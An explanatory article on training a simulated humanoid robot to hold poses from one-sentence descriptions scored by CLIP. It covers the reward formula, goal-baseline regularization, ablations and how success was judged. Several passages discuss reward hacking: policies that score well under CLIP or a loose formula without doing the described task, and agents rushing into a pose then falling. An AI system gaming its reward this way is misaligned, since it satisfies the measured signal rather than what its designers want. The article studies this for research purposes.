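# CLIP rewards for humanoid poses and the size of the encoder

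## How an image-text model can score a robot's pose

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Usually a programmer writes a formula for the reward, or people rate the agent's behaviour and a second program learns to imitate their ratings. From 2022 on, researchers also tried to get the reward from a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text together. The user describes the task in a sentence, and the reward is the model's score for how well a picture of the agent fits that sentence. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used a VLM called CLIP to train a simulated humanoid robot from sentences as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

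Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) were interested partly in AI safety. In their research group's summary of *VLM-RM*, they compared using CLIP as a reward to methods in which one language model supervises the training of another, and presented the humanoid as a small test case for that kind of oversight outside pure text. They did not propose it as sufficient to align powerful systems.

### Why a reward for kneeling is hard to come by

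At each time step the robot and its surroundings are in some state s, which for a simulated robot means the positions and velocities of all its parts. The agent takes an action a, here a set of torques at the joints. The simulator computes the next state s′, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward r = R(s, a, s′). The rule that maps what the agent observes to its actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later ones counting for less:

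g = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

Only R carries information about what the designer wants. If R tracks kneeling loosely, the agent may learn something else that earns a high reward. Suppose a programmer rewards the agent for keeping its torso low. Squatting and lying flat then earn as much as kneeling. A bonus for knees on the floor rules out squatting but also rewards crawling on all fours. Terms for an upright trunk and for holding still would help, but each needs a weight against the others, and the usual way to check the weights is to train an agent and look at what it does. This is laborious but possible in a simulator, where every joint angle is available. It is harder for a robot that has only a camera. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human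 Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of raw sensor readings and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted.

The limited evidence on how specialists write rewards suggests that they mostly use trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) drew on correspondence with researchers who had trained self-driving agents. All eight teams that described their process had picked a formula and then adjusted it by hand until the agent drove acceptably. This is a small sample from one field, and the paper offers only a suspicion that the practice is general. Writing good rewards can be hard even for small problems. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used a small artificial environment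 called Hungry-Thirsty as its testbed because earlier research had found practitioners struggling to write good rewards for it.

The alternative is to ask people. A person can't score every step when an agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so Christiano and colleagues trained a separate network, called a reward model, to predict human preferences. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one. The reward model assigned a number to every step of both clips, and training adjusted the model so that the clip the person preferred tended to get the higher total. The agent then learned from these numbers. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and a task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

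Rocamonde and colleagues call this route "very expensive", which needs some qualification, since an hour of somebody's time is not much for teaching a backflip. But every new task needs new feedback, and the person has to stay available while the agent trains. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start instead, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same rally over and over. Describing a task in a sentence takes seconds, and nobody has to watch the agent train. This saves considerable time for anyone who wants many behaviours, provided that something can turn the sentence into a usable number.

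### How CLIP places pictures and sentences in one space

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder is a network that turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet.

Training is a matching game. The program draws a batch of N image-caption pairs, encodes all the images and all the captions, and compares every image with every caption, which gives an N × N table of similarities. The N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs and all the rest to mismatches. Both encoders then change slightly, so that the true pairs become more similar and the mismatches less so. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so a single table holds more than a billion mismatches. For the k-th image, with embedding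 iₖ and caption embedding tₖ, the quantity that training pushes down is

−log [ exp(iₖ·tₖ / τ) / Σₙ exp(iₖ·tₙ / τ) ]

plus the same expression with images and captions exchanged. The fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for the image out of all the captions in the batch, if higher similarity means a higher chance of being picked. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect that probability.

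The two encoders share one vector space because the loss depends only on comparisons between image vectors and text vectors. Neither encoder has a target of its own, such as a fixed list of object names. The two vectors must therefore have the same number of components, and the loss falls only if the image vector for a photograph of a kneeling person points in roughly the same direction as the text vector for "a person kneeling". Once this holds across hundreds of millions of captions, one can compare a new sentence with a new picture without further training, which researchers call zero-shot use.

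*Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions of their common space. The separation exists before training because two randomly initialised encoders each confine their outputs to a narrow cone, and the two cones point in different directions. Training preserves this separation. Later research has largely supported this finding, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes the gap as an inherent feature of models trained this way. The similarity between a picture and a sentence therefore means little as an absolute number, but it is informative for comparing several pictures against the same sentence.

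This is mostly good enough for reinforcement learning. If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The reward needs to be higher for frames that show kneeling than for frames that do not.

Earlier work gave some reason to expect CLIP's scores to agree with people's. *CLIPScore* (2021) graded captions by their similarity to the image, and its grades correlated with human judgements better than those of existing measures that compare a caption with human-written ones. It did worse on news captions, where a reader needs background knowledge. Scoring a robot's pose is harder than grading captions, because a bad caption often names the wrong object or scene, while two frames of a training run show the same robot on the same floor with its legs in different positions.

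### From a cosine to a reward

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors component by component, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

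Here is a small case with invented numbers. Let the text encoder turn "a humanoid robot kneeling" into t = (2, 1, 2). Let the image encoder turn a frame of the robot on its knees into k = (1, 2, 2) and a frame of it standing into u = (2, −2, 1). Each of these vectors has length 3, since the squares of its components add up to 9. Then

cos(t, k) = (2·1 + 1·2 + 2·2) / (3·3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

cos(t, u) = (2·2 + 1·(−2) + 2·1) / (3·3) = 4/9 ≈ 0.44

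The kneeling frame fits the sentence better. Doubling k to (2, 4, 4) would double both the top and the bottom of the fraction and leave the score at 0.89, so the score depends only on the vectors' directions. Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of components or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

To get a reward, Rocamonde and colleagues put a rendered picture of the robot where the example has an invented vector. Write l for the sentence, ψ(s) for the image that the simulator draws of state s, and CLIP_L and CLIP_I for the text and image encoders. The CLIP reward is

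R_CLIP(s) = CLIP_L(l) · CLIP_I(ψ(s)) / ( ‖CLIP_L(l)‖ ‖CLIP_I(ψ(s))‖ )

The model encodes the sentence only once. At each time step, it encodes the current frame, and the agent's reward is the cosine between the frame's embedding and the sentence's. With the invented numbers and without discounting, an agent that kneels through a hundred-step episode gets a total reward of about 89, one that stands gets about 44, and one that drops to its knees halfway through gets a total in between. Reinforcement learning can work with differences like these, and it goes faster if a half-bent pose scores a little higher than an upright one, because the agent is then rewarded for partial success.

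The formula scores a single still image, without any record of earlier frames, so it suits poses that the robot should reach and hold better than movements such as a somersault. Rocamonde and colleagues used only goals of the first kind and suggested video encoders for the rest. The formula also gives nearly the same reward to any two poses that the image encoder represents similarly, however different they look to a person, and further training of the policy cannot make up for a distinction missing from the reward.

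### The humanoid

The robot in the study is Humanoid-v4, a standard test body that runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, a widely used collection of reinforcement learning environments, and its *Humanoid* page gives the robot's specification. The agent controls seventeen torques: three at the abdomen, three at each hip, one at each knee, two at each shoulder and one at each elbow. The wrists and ankles have no motors. By default the agent observes 376 numbers, including joint angles, velocities, the masses and inertias of the body parts, and the forces acting on them. The body has thirteen parts, and the arms end at the forearm, with no separate hand.

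The sources disagree about the environment's standard task. Rocamonde and colleagues describe it as standing up, with a reward based on the height of the robot's centre of mass. According to the Farama documentation, the goal of Humanoid-v4 is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling. The robot starts upright and receives a fixed reward for each step on which its torso stays within a permitted range of heights, plus a reward for forward speed, minus penalties for large motor forces and hard contacts. The Farama documentation lists the height-based reward under *Humanoid Standup*, a related environment with the same robot body. In that environment, the robot starts lying flat on the ground, with its torso about ten centimetres up, and receives more reward the higher it raises its torso.

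The mismatch doesn't affect the main experiment, since the CLIP reward replaces the built-in one either way, but it does affect how to read one of the results. If the study kept the default start of Humanoid-v4, the robot in its "standing up" task was already on its feet and only had to stay there, which is much easier than getting up off the floor. The Standup reward is also a useful contrast with kneeling. A reward for standing takes one line of code because the simulator already tracks height as a single number, whereas there is no such number for the lotus position.

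### What others had tried by 2023

Earlier results with text alone had been discouraging. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (Cui, Niekum and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP could pick out, from recordings of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, the frames in which the arm had reached a goal such as an open microwave. When the goal was a picture from the same kitchen, 90.8% of the top-ranked frames were correct, and with pictures from the internet 60.7% were. With a text description only 9.8% were correct, slightly below the 11.4% expected from random choice. When the team then trained policies on these similarity scores, they used internet pictures as goals, not text. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, did train agents on text, with a reward almost identical to the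 formula above (a dot product between the two embeddings). An agent learned to balance a double pendulum on a simulated cart, but the reward failed for pushing, stacking and placing objects. They traced the failures to CLIP's inability to tell where objects are in relation to one another. They then automatically generated captions for images of the robot's workspace, describing for example one block lying to the left of another, and trained CLIP further on those. With the retrained model, all three tasks worked about as well as with a reward computed from the objects' true positions. Rocamonde and colleagues cite other groups that had also adapted their models first. One built a Minecraft reward model that needed a large amount of labelled game data, and another fine-tuned a VLM to detect whether a task had succeeded but never used it to train a policy.

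Rocamonde and colleagues asked whether CLIP, without the extra training and given only one sentence describing a pose, could provide a reward good enough for a humanoid to learn poses for which nobody had written a formula. They also asked whether the answer depended on the size of the CLIP model.

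## Training the humanoid to kneel from one sentence

Rocamonde and colleagues tried eight poses and examined kneeling most closely. They tuned the training settings on it and used it to test how much the look of the scene, the camera and the size of the CLIP model mattered. The task sentence, "a humanoid robot kneeling", was the first wording they tried.

### The training loop

Once CLIP has encoded the task sentence, training repeats the following steps.

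1. The policy reads the current state and chooses seventeen joint torques. The simulator applies them and computes the next state.
2. The program stores the transition, meaning the state, the action and the next state, in a first buffer. The transition has no reward yet.
3. Once this buffer holds 3,200 transitions, the program renders a frame for each of them and passes the frames through CLIP's image encoder as one batch.
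4. The program computes the CLIP reward for each frame, attaches it to the transition and moves the transition to a second buffer.
5. The learning algorithm draws transitions from the second buffer and uses them to update the policy.

A simulator can return a hand-written reward at every step because it is quick to calculate. A large image encoder is slow on single images and much more efficient on thousands at once, so the program waits for a full batch. Some rewards therefore arrive thousands of steps after the actions they score. This does no harm as long as the learning algorithm can learn from stored experience, as the one in the study can.

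The humanoid is trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains two kinds of network together. The critic estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts towards actions with high estimates. "Soft" refers to a bonus for keeping the choice of action partly random, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives instead of settling too early on one way of moving.

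The CLIP reward enters only through the critic. Leaving out the bonus for randomness, each update moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the stored reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action that the current policy would choose there. SAC would work in the same way if r came from a formula for the height of the torso. It also gets no hint from CLIP about how to improve a pose. If a frame scores 0.25 and a later one 0.27, nothing in those two numbers indicates which joint made the difference. The critic has to work that out from many transitions, and this is one reason why training takes so long.

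### Settings and scale

Each run lasted 10 million steps, in episodes of 100 steps, so the robot made about 100,000 attempts. The program only collected experience for the first 50,000 steps, then made 100 SAC updates for every 100 steps in the simulator, with a learning rate of 0.0006 and a discount factor of 0.95. It saved a checkpoint, a copy of the policy, every 128,000 steps, which left 78 checkpoints after a full run. Rocamonde and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward, so no one had to search for a good one by hand.

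The simulation ran on ordinary processors. Four NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics processors (GPUs) shared the rendering and the CLIP inference, and a single GPU of the same type handled the SAC updates. At one frame per step, a run needs 10 million passes through the image encoder, or 3,125 batches of 3,200. Montesinos wrote the parallel rendering so the team could use the larger CLIP models. The extra computing therefore offsets a good part of the saving in human time.

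One step of Humanoid-v4 lasts 0.015 seconds by default, according to the Farama Foundation. If the study kept that value, each 100-step episode lasted 1.5 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for the environment's usual 1,000 steps, and the whole run covered about 42 hours of simulated time. An episode counted as a success if the robot knelt for at least half of it, or 0.75 seconds under the same assumption. The robot also needed some of the 1.5 seconds to get down, since a free fall of half a metre takes about 0.3 seconds, or 20 steps.

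With a discount factor of 0.95, the weights on all future rewards add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the agent is trained to maximize reward mostly over the next twenty steps or so. This is long enough for dropping to the knees and staying there, but 0.95 would be a poor choice for a task that requires long preparation without any reward.

Another rule in the standard environment would have interfered with training the robot to kneel. By default, as the Farama Foundation documents, an episode ends when the height of the robot's torso, which starts at 1.4 metres, leaves the range from 1.0 to 2.0 metres. A kneeling robot would probably be below the lower limit, and one sitting on the floor certainly would. The rule would also make tasks where the robot has to stay upright easier. If every frame earns a positive reward, an agent collects more by making the episode last longer, so it would learn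 not to fall over regardless of the sentence. Rocamonde and colleagues removed such rules from their two simpler test environments for this reason. They do not mention the rule for the humanoid, but their fixed episode length of 100 steps implies that they switched it off there too.

The researchers adjusted the SAC settings in preliminary experiments until kneeling worked, then used them unchanged for the other seven poses. The kneeling result therefore makes the method look a little better than it is. The other poses are a fairer test of how it handles a new sentence without further tuning.

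### What the policy observes

CLIP receives rendered images of the robot, but the policy almost certainly does not. The paper introduces its method as one for "vision-based" reinforcement learning, in which the agent's observations are images, and never explicitly states what the humanoid's policy takes as input. In its pseudocode, however, SAC learns from the states themselves, and the rendered image ψ(s) is used only to compute the reward. The default observation in Humanoid-v4 is the list of 376 body measurements described in the previous section. The policy that the team trained with SAC in one of the simpler environments was also a small network with two layers of 64 units, a design that is common for short lists of numbers but unusual for images.

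Because of this division of labour, only training requires the camera and the image encoder. The policy itself is small enough to run on almost any hardware.

The reward needs only a picture and a sentence, but the policy relies on exact measurements of the robot's body, which also limits what the experiment can show about robots outside a simulator. A physical robot has sensors for some of these measurements and would have to estimate the rest. Learning to kneel from camera images alone would be harder, because the agent would have to work out the robot's posture from the pixels while learning to control it.

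This arrangement is helpful for the next experiment. If the policy never receives the picture as input, repainting the scene or moving the camera changes the reward but nothing else about the task.

### Repainting the robot and moving the camera

Rocamonde and colleagues changed the colours of the humanoid's body and of the background to make the scene look more realistic. They also replaced the standard camera, which follows the robot, with a fixed one that points at it from slightly above. The standard camera suits the environment's usual task of walking, since the robot would otherwise leave the picture. But the team found that, for some poses, its view could make the result impossible to judge. To see how much each change contributed, they trained the robot to kneel under three conditions.

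| Textures | Camera | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| More realistic | Original | 91% |
| More realistic | Fixed, angled down | 100% |

On their project website, Rocamonde and colleagues name the textures as the most important change, and their paper describes the camera as less critical for this task. The results mostly support this, but they report no result for the original textures with the fixed camera. The new textures raised the success rate from 36% to 91%, and the camera, changed second, raised it to 100%. The camera might have helped much more if the team had changed it first. They also give only one success rate for each condition, with no indication of how much it varied between seeds. The 55-point gain from the textures is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 9-point gain from the camera could be.

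The robot knelt successfully in more than a third of episodes even without the texture change, which the paper calls "crucial to making the CLIP reward model work". For this pose, the standard rendering seems to weaken the reward signal but not eliminate it.

Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that CLIP gives better rewards for more photographic scenes because an encoder is less reliable on images unlike those it has learned from. CLIP's training images include a great many photographs and presumably very few pictures of a jointed test dummy on a bare simulated floor. Their supporting evidence comes from MountainCar, a standard task in which a small car has to reach the top of a hill. The agent failed to learn from CLIP rewards with the default, very schematic drawing, but with textures on the car and the mountain it succeeded every time at most settings of the adjustment described below.

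The explanation is plausible, but neither experiment isolates realism. The team designed the MountainCar textures to make the picture look more like "a car at the peak of a mountain", which is nearly the task sentence, so the new picture was closer to both the sentence and a photograph. On the humanoid, the new colours may simply have made the limbs easier to tell apart from the floor. Training the humanoid with unrealistic but high-contrast colours could separate the effects of realism and visibility. If the robot knelt as reliably as it did with realistic colours, visibility would be the better explanation.

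In a later paper, *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot's limbs often hide one another from a single viewpoint, and that finding the view with the least overlap can take a lot of effort and expertise. They recorded simulated robots from four directions, 90 degrees apart, and found that the same behaviour could get different scores depending on the angle. Front views often scored higher because more of the body was visible. If an agent is trained with one camera, part of its reward may therefore depend on which way the robot is facing.

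Luo and colleagues' remedy also avoids rendering a frame at every step. The program occasionally records short videos of the robot from different sides, and a video-text model scores each one against the task sentence. A separate network learns to give each body state a number, so that the difference between two videos' average numbers predicts which video fits the sentence better, much as Christiano and colleagues' reward model predicted which clip a person would prefer. The agent can then get its reward from the body state alone. Luo and colleagues report consistently better results than with the single-frame method on nineteen tasks, nine of them with a humanoid. Their system also uses video instead of still images and combines the model's score with the task's ordinary reward in a new way, so these results don't isolate the effect of the extra viewpoints.

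The ablation qualifies the claim that one sentence is enough to specify a task. It is still remarkable that the agent received no other description of kneeling. But the researchers had also chosen the colours and camera position with CLIP's weaknesses in mind, and without those choices the success rate was 36%. The same scene was used for all eight poses, so this work did not have to be repeated for each one.

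### Adding a second sentence

An image encoder's vector for a frame reflects much that has nothing to do with kneeling, including the floor, the lighting, the robot's colours and its place in the picture. If these vary during training, the vector's cosine similarity to the task sentence's embedding will vary too, making the agent's reward noisier. Rocamonde and colleagues propose goal-baseline regularization to reduce this noise.

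The user also writes a baseline sentence that describes the scene without the goal, in this case "a humanoid robot". The goal sentence differs only by the word "kneeling", so the direction from the baseline's vector to the goal's vector should roughly represent what that word adds. The adjustment gives full weight to a frame's position along this direction and less weight to everything else.

Let g be the vector of the goal sentence, b the vector of the baseline and v the vector of the frame, each scaled to length 1. Let L be the straight line through the points g and b. The point on L closest to v is the projection of v onto L:

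proj(v) = b + [ (v − b)·(g − b) / ‖g − b‖² ] (g − b)

The adjusted reward is then

R = 1 − ½ ‖ α proj(v) + (1 − α) v − g ‖²

The adjustment moves the frame's vector a fraction α of the way to the line, where α is between 0 and 1. The closer the resulting vector is to the goal, the higher the reward.

With α = 0 the vector does not move, and the reward is 1 − ½‖v − g‖². This looks different from the cosine but is the same thing. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

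‖v − g‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖g‖² − 2 v·g = 2 − 2 v·g

because both vectors have length 1. Half of this is 1 − v·g, and subtracting that from 1 leaves v·g, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine. The original CLIP reward is therefore the special case in which the baseline sentence has no influence.

For other values of α, it helps to split the distance from v to g into two parts at right angles. Let p be the distance along the line, from proj(v) to g, and let q be the distance from v to the line. By Pythagoras's theorem the reward becomes

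R = 1 − ½ [ p² + (1 − α)² q² ]

Raising α shrinks the effect of q and leaves p unchanged. At α = 0.5 the squared distance from the line counts for a quarter of its full value, and at α = 1 it does not count at all. This can change the ranking of frames only because q differs from frame to frame. If q were the same in every frame, shrinking its effect would add the same constant to every reward.

In a two-dimensional example, again with invented numbers, let g = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (−0.6, 0.8). The line through them is horizontal, at height 0.8, so projecting a vector onto it replaces the second component with 0.8. The first component represents kneeling and the second represents everything else. The example uses three frames, which show the robot kneeling, the robot standing, and an empty floor after the robot has left the picture.

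| Frame | Vector | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.800 | 0.901 | 0.935 |
| Standing | (0, 1) | 0.800 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Empty floor | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.280 | 0.680 | 1.000 |

We can check the entry for the kneeling frame at α = 0.5. The frame's projection is (0.96, 0.8), and the point halfway between the frame and its projection is (0.96, 0.54). Subtracting g gives (0.36, −0.26), whose squared length is 0.1296 + 0.0676 = 0.1972. Half of that is 0.0986, so the reward is 1 − 0.0986 ≈ 0.901.

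With the plain cosine, kneeling and standing earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The kneeling frame is closer to the goal in its first component, the one that matters, but its second component is further off, which cancels the advantage. Kneeling earns 0.086 more than standing at α = 0.5 and 0.115 more at α = 1. It still doesn't earn the maximum reward, because its first component is larger than the goal's and the formula penalizes overshooting g as well as falling short of it.

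The third row shows the problem with α = 1. The empty floor has the same first component as the goal, so when the formula ignores the second component, a picture with no robot in it earns a perfect score. At α = 0.5 it clearly ranks last. Rocamonde and colleagues kept α adjustable because they could not be sure that the direction between two sentences captures everything relevant to the task. In their experiments, most intermediate values worked better than either 0 or 1.

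The benefit of regularization varied between tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the plain cosine similarity was already highest with the pole upright, and regularization changed little. In MountainCar with textures, stronger regularization made the reward rise towards the goal in much the same shape as the hill. For kneeling, regularization brought the reward closer to human labels of individual frames, by an amount that depended on the size of the encoder.

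Choosing α for a new pose requires the kind of work the method was supposed to avoid. To know that 0.4 is better than 0.1, somebody has to label frames or train several policies and compare them. Rocamonde and colleagues left the adjustment out of their main results on all eight poses. The humanoid that knelt in 100% of episodes had learned from the plain cosine with a single sentence.

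## The five poses learned and how success was judged

Rocamonde and colleagues report a 100% success rate for five poses, including kneeling. A human rater judged success by comparing the trained robot's behaviour with a written criterion that was not used in training.

| Pose | Task sentence | What the rater required |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "a humanoid robot kneeling" | Both knees on the floor; not losing balance, not kneeling in the air |
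| Lotus position | "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | Seated, knees on the floor and facing outwards, feet facing inwards |
| Standing up | "a humanoid robot standing up" | Standing without falling |
| Arms raised | "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | Standing with both arms raised |
| Side splits | "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | On the floor in the side splits, legs stretched out |

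Staying upright is already part of the environment's ordinary task, so only four of these poses are new.

According to the paper, these were the first sentences the team tried. Searching for the right wording would have reintroduced human feedback, because someone would have had to train a policy on each version, watch it and decide whether to rewrite the sentence. The team did try other wordings for the three poses that fell short, without much improvement.

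Two of the five sentences add an activity to the name of the pose. The lotus sentence has the robot "meditating" and the splits sentence has it "practicing gymnastics". Captions of photographs of people in these poses probably often mention those activities, so the extra words may help CLIP find the right images. The team did not report a comparison with shorter prompts, such as "a humanoid robot doing the splits", so it is unclear whether the extra words improve the result.

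### How demanding the criteria were

The criterion for kneeling is stricter than the prompt. A person on one knee is kneeling, but the rater required both knees on the floor. The rule against kneeling in the air addresses a weakness of scoring still images, because in a single frame a robot folding its legs as it falls can look much like one that has landed on its knees.

The criterion for the lotus position was looser than the full pose, in which each foot rests on the opposite thigh. The rater required only that the knees point outwards and the feet inwards, which also describes ordinary cross-legged sitting. Since the robot's feet are round, "facing inwards" can hardly mean more than that the shins point towards the middle. The robot learned to sit on the floor with its legs folded, which nobody had written a reward for, but the 100% success rate doesn't establish that it learned the full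 lotus position.

The 2023 criterion, "both arms raised", doesn't specify how high, so arms held above the head or out at shoulder height could both pass. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025), which used the same robot with the same changes to textures and camera, counted an arm as up only when it was above the head and treated arms held out at shoulder height as a separate pose.

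In the same later study, the robot began each episode upright, slightly above the ground, with its arms curled towards its chest. This matches the default start in the Farama Foundation's documentation, and Rocamonde and colleagues mention no change to it. Their robot therefore almost certainly only had to stay on its feet in the "standing up" task.

Standing for half an episode (50 steps, or about 0.75 seconds) is an easy test. A stiff 1.5-metre pole, balanced on one end and tilted by one degree, takes more than a second to tip to twenty degrees. A jointed robot with slack knees would collapse sooner, but it would still be upright for some of those 50 steps without having learned anything. The paper gives no success rate for an untrained policy, so it is hard to tell how much of the 100% for standing is due to learning. Kneeling, the lotus position and the splits don't have this problem,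 because the robot doesn't start close to any of them.

### Labelling a hundred episodes

Victoriano Montesinos, one of the paper's five authors, rated the episodes. For each pose, he watched 100 episodes of one policy and estimated, without counting frame by frame, for how many of each episode's 100 steps the robot met the criterion. He sorted the episodes into five buckets, for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps in the pose, and an episode in the 50 bucket or higher counted as a success.

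The buckets make the threshold slightly imprecise. If Montesinos chose the nearest bucket, an episode with 38 good steps would have gone into the 50 bucket and passed, which lowers the requirement to less than 0.6 seconds. The paper is also inconsistent about the boundary. It defines success as "at least 50%" of the steps, but the caption to the detailed results refers to values "above 50 steps". If success requires more than 50 steps, a pose could reach 100% only if every episode landed in the 75 or 100 bucket, which would be a considerably better result.

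Ratings from one person who helped build the system are weak evidence, and Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol is "very basic" and possibly biased. Without a second rater, we can't measure how well two people would agree on, for instance, when a robot is "losing balance". But the rater was clearly willing to fail a policy, since he gave two of the other poses 0%, and kneeling only 36% when the robot had its original textures. A moderate bias in his favour could have moved borderline episodes into a higher category, but it is unlikely to have made him rate a robot that never knelt as one that always did. A later repeat of the experiment on a different humanoid used 25 outside raters.

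### One policy out of 312

For each pose, the team trained four times with different seeds and saved 78 checkpoints per run. Montesinos rated the policy with the highest CLIP reward among the 312 checkpoints.

Picking the highest CLIP score out of 312 is a mildly demanding test of the reward, because it favours any policy that scores well without doing what the sentence describes, which is known as reward hacking. For each of these five poses, a person also accepted the policy that CLIP scored highest.

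But because of this choice, the 100% describes only one trained policy. All 100 episodes start from nearly the same position, since the environment adds only small random changes to the robot's initial posture and velocity. If the policy's true success rate were below 97%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 100 episodes. The figure doesn't measure how often training produces such a policy, because the other three runs could have failed completely without affecting it.

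Suppose that each training run has an even chance of ending in a good policy, and that the CLIP reward reliably singles out a good one if there is one. The chance that at least one run in four succeeds is then

1 − (1 − 0.5)⁴ ≈ 0.94

Even if only one run in four worked on average, four runs would still produce at least one good policy 68% of the time. A table of 100% success rates can therefore come from a training process that often fails. This hardly matters to a user who needs one kneeling robot and can train four policies and keep the best. Doing so takes 40 million frames through the image encoder per pose. The failures matter more when comparing methods or encoders, because a difference between two selected policies may come from the random seeds.

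The episodes also don't test how robust the policy is. Nobody pushed the robot, started it lying down, or let it continue beyond 100 steps. A robot that kneels from a standing start and is still kneeling 1.5 seconds later might fall over in the third second, and this would affect neither the policy's training nor its rating.

### Robots that fall over

The robots did fall during the episodes. In a discussion of the work on LessWrong, a commenter who had watched the videos noticed that the robots usually fell over after reaching the assigned position, and asked whether the agent was rewarded only for being in the pose at one moment and so had no goal afterward.

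Lindner, who led the project, replied that the agent receives a reward at every step and that the team wanted it to hold the pose throughout. He attributed the falls more to the training of the policy than to the CLIP reward, noting that this reward typically drops at the end of an episode if the robot falls. A policy that held the pose would therefore have earned more reward than the ones the team obtained, but the learning algorithm failed to find one.

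The rule for counting successes allows robots that eventually fall over to score 100%. If a robot reaches its pose at step 10 and topples at step 60, it has held the pose for 50 steps, and the episode counts as a success. The criteria exclude the frames in which the robot is falling, but not those before the fall.

Lindner's observation is good evidence on the commenter's point. If CLIP had scored a robot sprawled on the floor as highly as a kneeling one, the reward would have been at fault, and more training would not have helped. But in his explanation he leaves out the discount factor of 0.95, which lets an agent gain by rushing into a pose even if it cannot then keep its balance.

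To see the size of this effect, let every step in the pose earn an amount d more than any step outside it, and compare two policies. The hasty one is in the pose from step 10 until it falls at step 60. The careful one takes until step 25 to get there and stays to the end of the episode. Seen from the start, their extra returns are

hasty: d (0.95¹⁰ + 0.95¹¹ + … + 0.95⁵⁹) ≈ 11.1 d

careful: d (0.95²⁵ + 0.95²⁶ + … + 0.95⁹⁹) ≈ 5.4 d

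The careful policy holds the pose for 75 steps and the hasty one for 50, but the hasty policy has twice the discounted return, which is what training maximizes. With the discount factor of 0.9999 that the team used for MountainCar, the careful policy's return would be about 1.5 times the hasty one's.

Lindner is still right that a policy that got into position just as fast and then stayed there would beat both. Whether the robot can physically do that probably depends on the pose. Sitting on the floor with the legs spread is stable, but a robot that drops hard onto its knees has to absorb its own momentum. The paper reports no humanoid runs with other discount factors, so it is unclear how much of the falling comes from this setting and how much from SAC's failure to find better policies. In either case, CLIP is not at fault, as Lindner maintained.

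In some experiments, the team used a curriculum that made the task gradually harder by starting with short episodes and lengthening them, and the robots fell over less. They left this out of the final experiments because they mainly wanted to show that the CLIP reward works with off-the-shelf learning algorithms. That choice is reasonable for a study of rewards, but it suggests that the same reward could have produced better policies than the published ones.

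### The published videos

Rocamonde and colleagues put videos of the trained robots on their project website. They explain there that the numerical evaluations rely on human labels and "might be misleading". The site has a video for each of the eight poses, with its task sentence and success rate. It also has videos of the kneeling task for each of the four encoders and each of the three combinations of textures and camera.

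The videos show details that the success rates don't, such as whether the lotus position is more than sitting cross-legged, how high the raised arms go, and whether the robot stays in its pose or falls over. The commenter on LessWrong learned about the falls from the videos. A reader who disagrees with the written criterion can also apply a different one to the episodes shown.

A few sample episodes can't confirm a success rate measured over a hundred episodes, and they come from the selected policies. To judge how reliable the training is, a reader would need the results of all four seeds or would have to rerun the team's published code with new seeds.

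## The three poses that failed

The robot did not properly learn the other three poses. Each requires it to stay upright with its arms or one leg in a particular position.

| Pose | Task sentence | What the rater required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on hips | "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | Standing with both hands at the base of the hips, not on the chest | 64% |
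| Arms crossed | "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | Standing with arms crossed; hands that only touch do not count | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | Only one leg on the floor, without losing balance | 0% |

Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that standing on one leg is very hard or even impossible for this robot because its feet are round. The two arm poses look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers conjecture that CLIP can't distinguish such small differences in posture. In their abstract, however, they attribute all the failures they encountered to known limitations of vision-language models, which excludes the shape of the feet as a cause.

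### What the robots probably did instead

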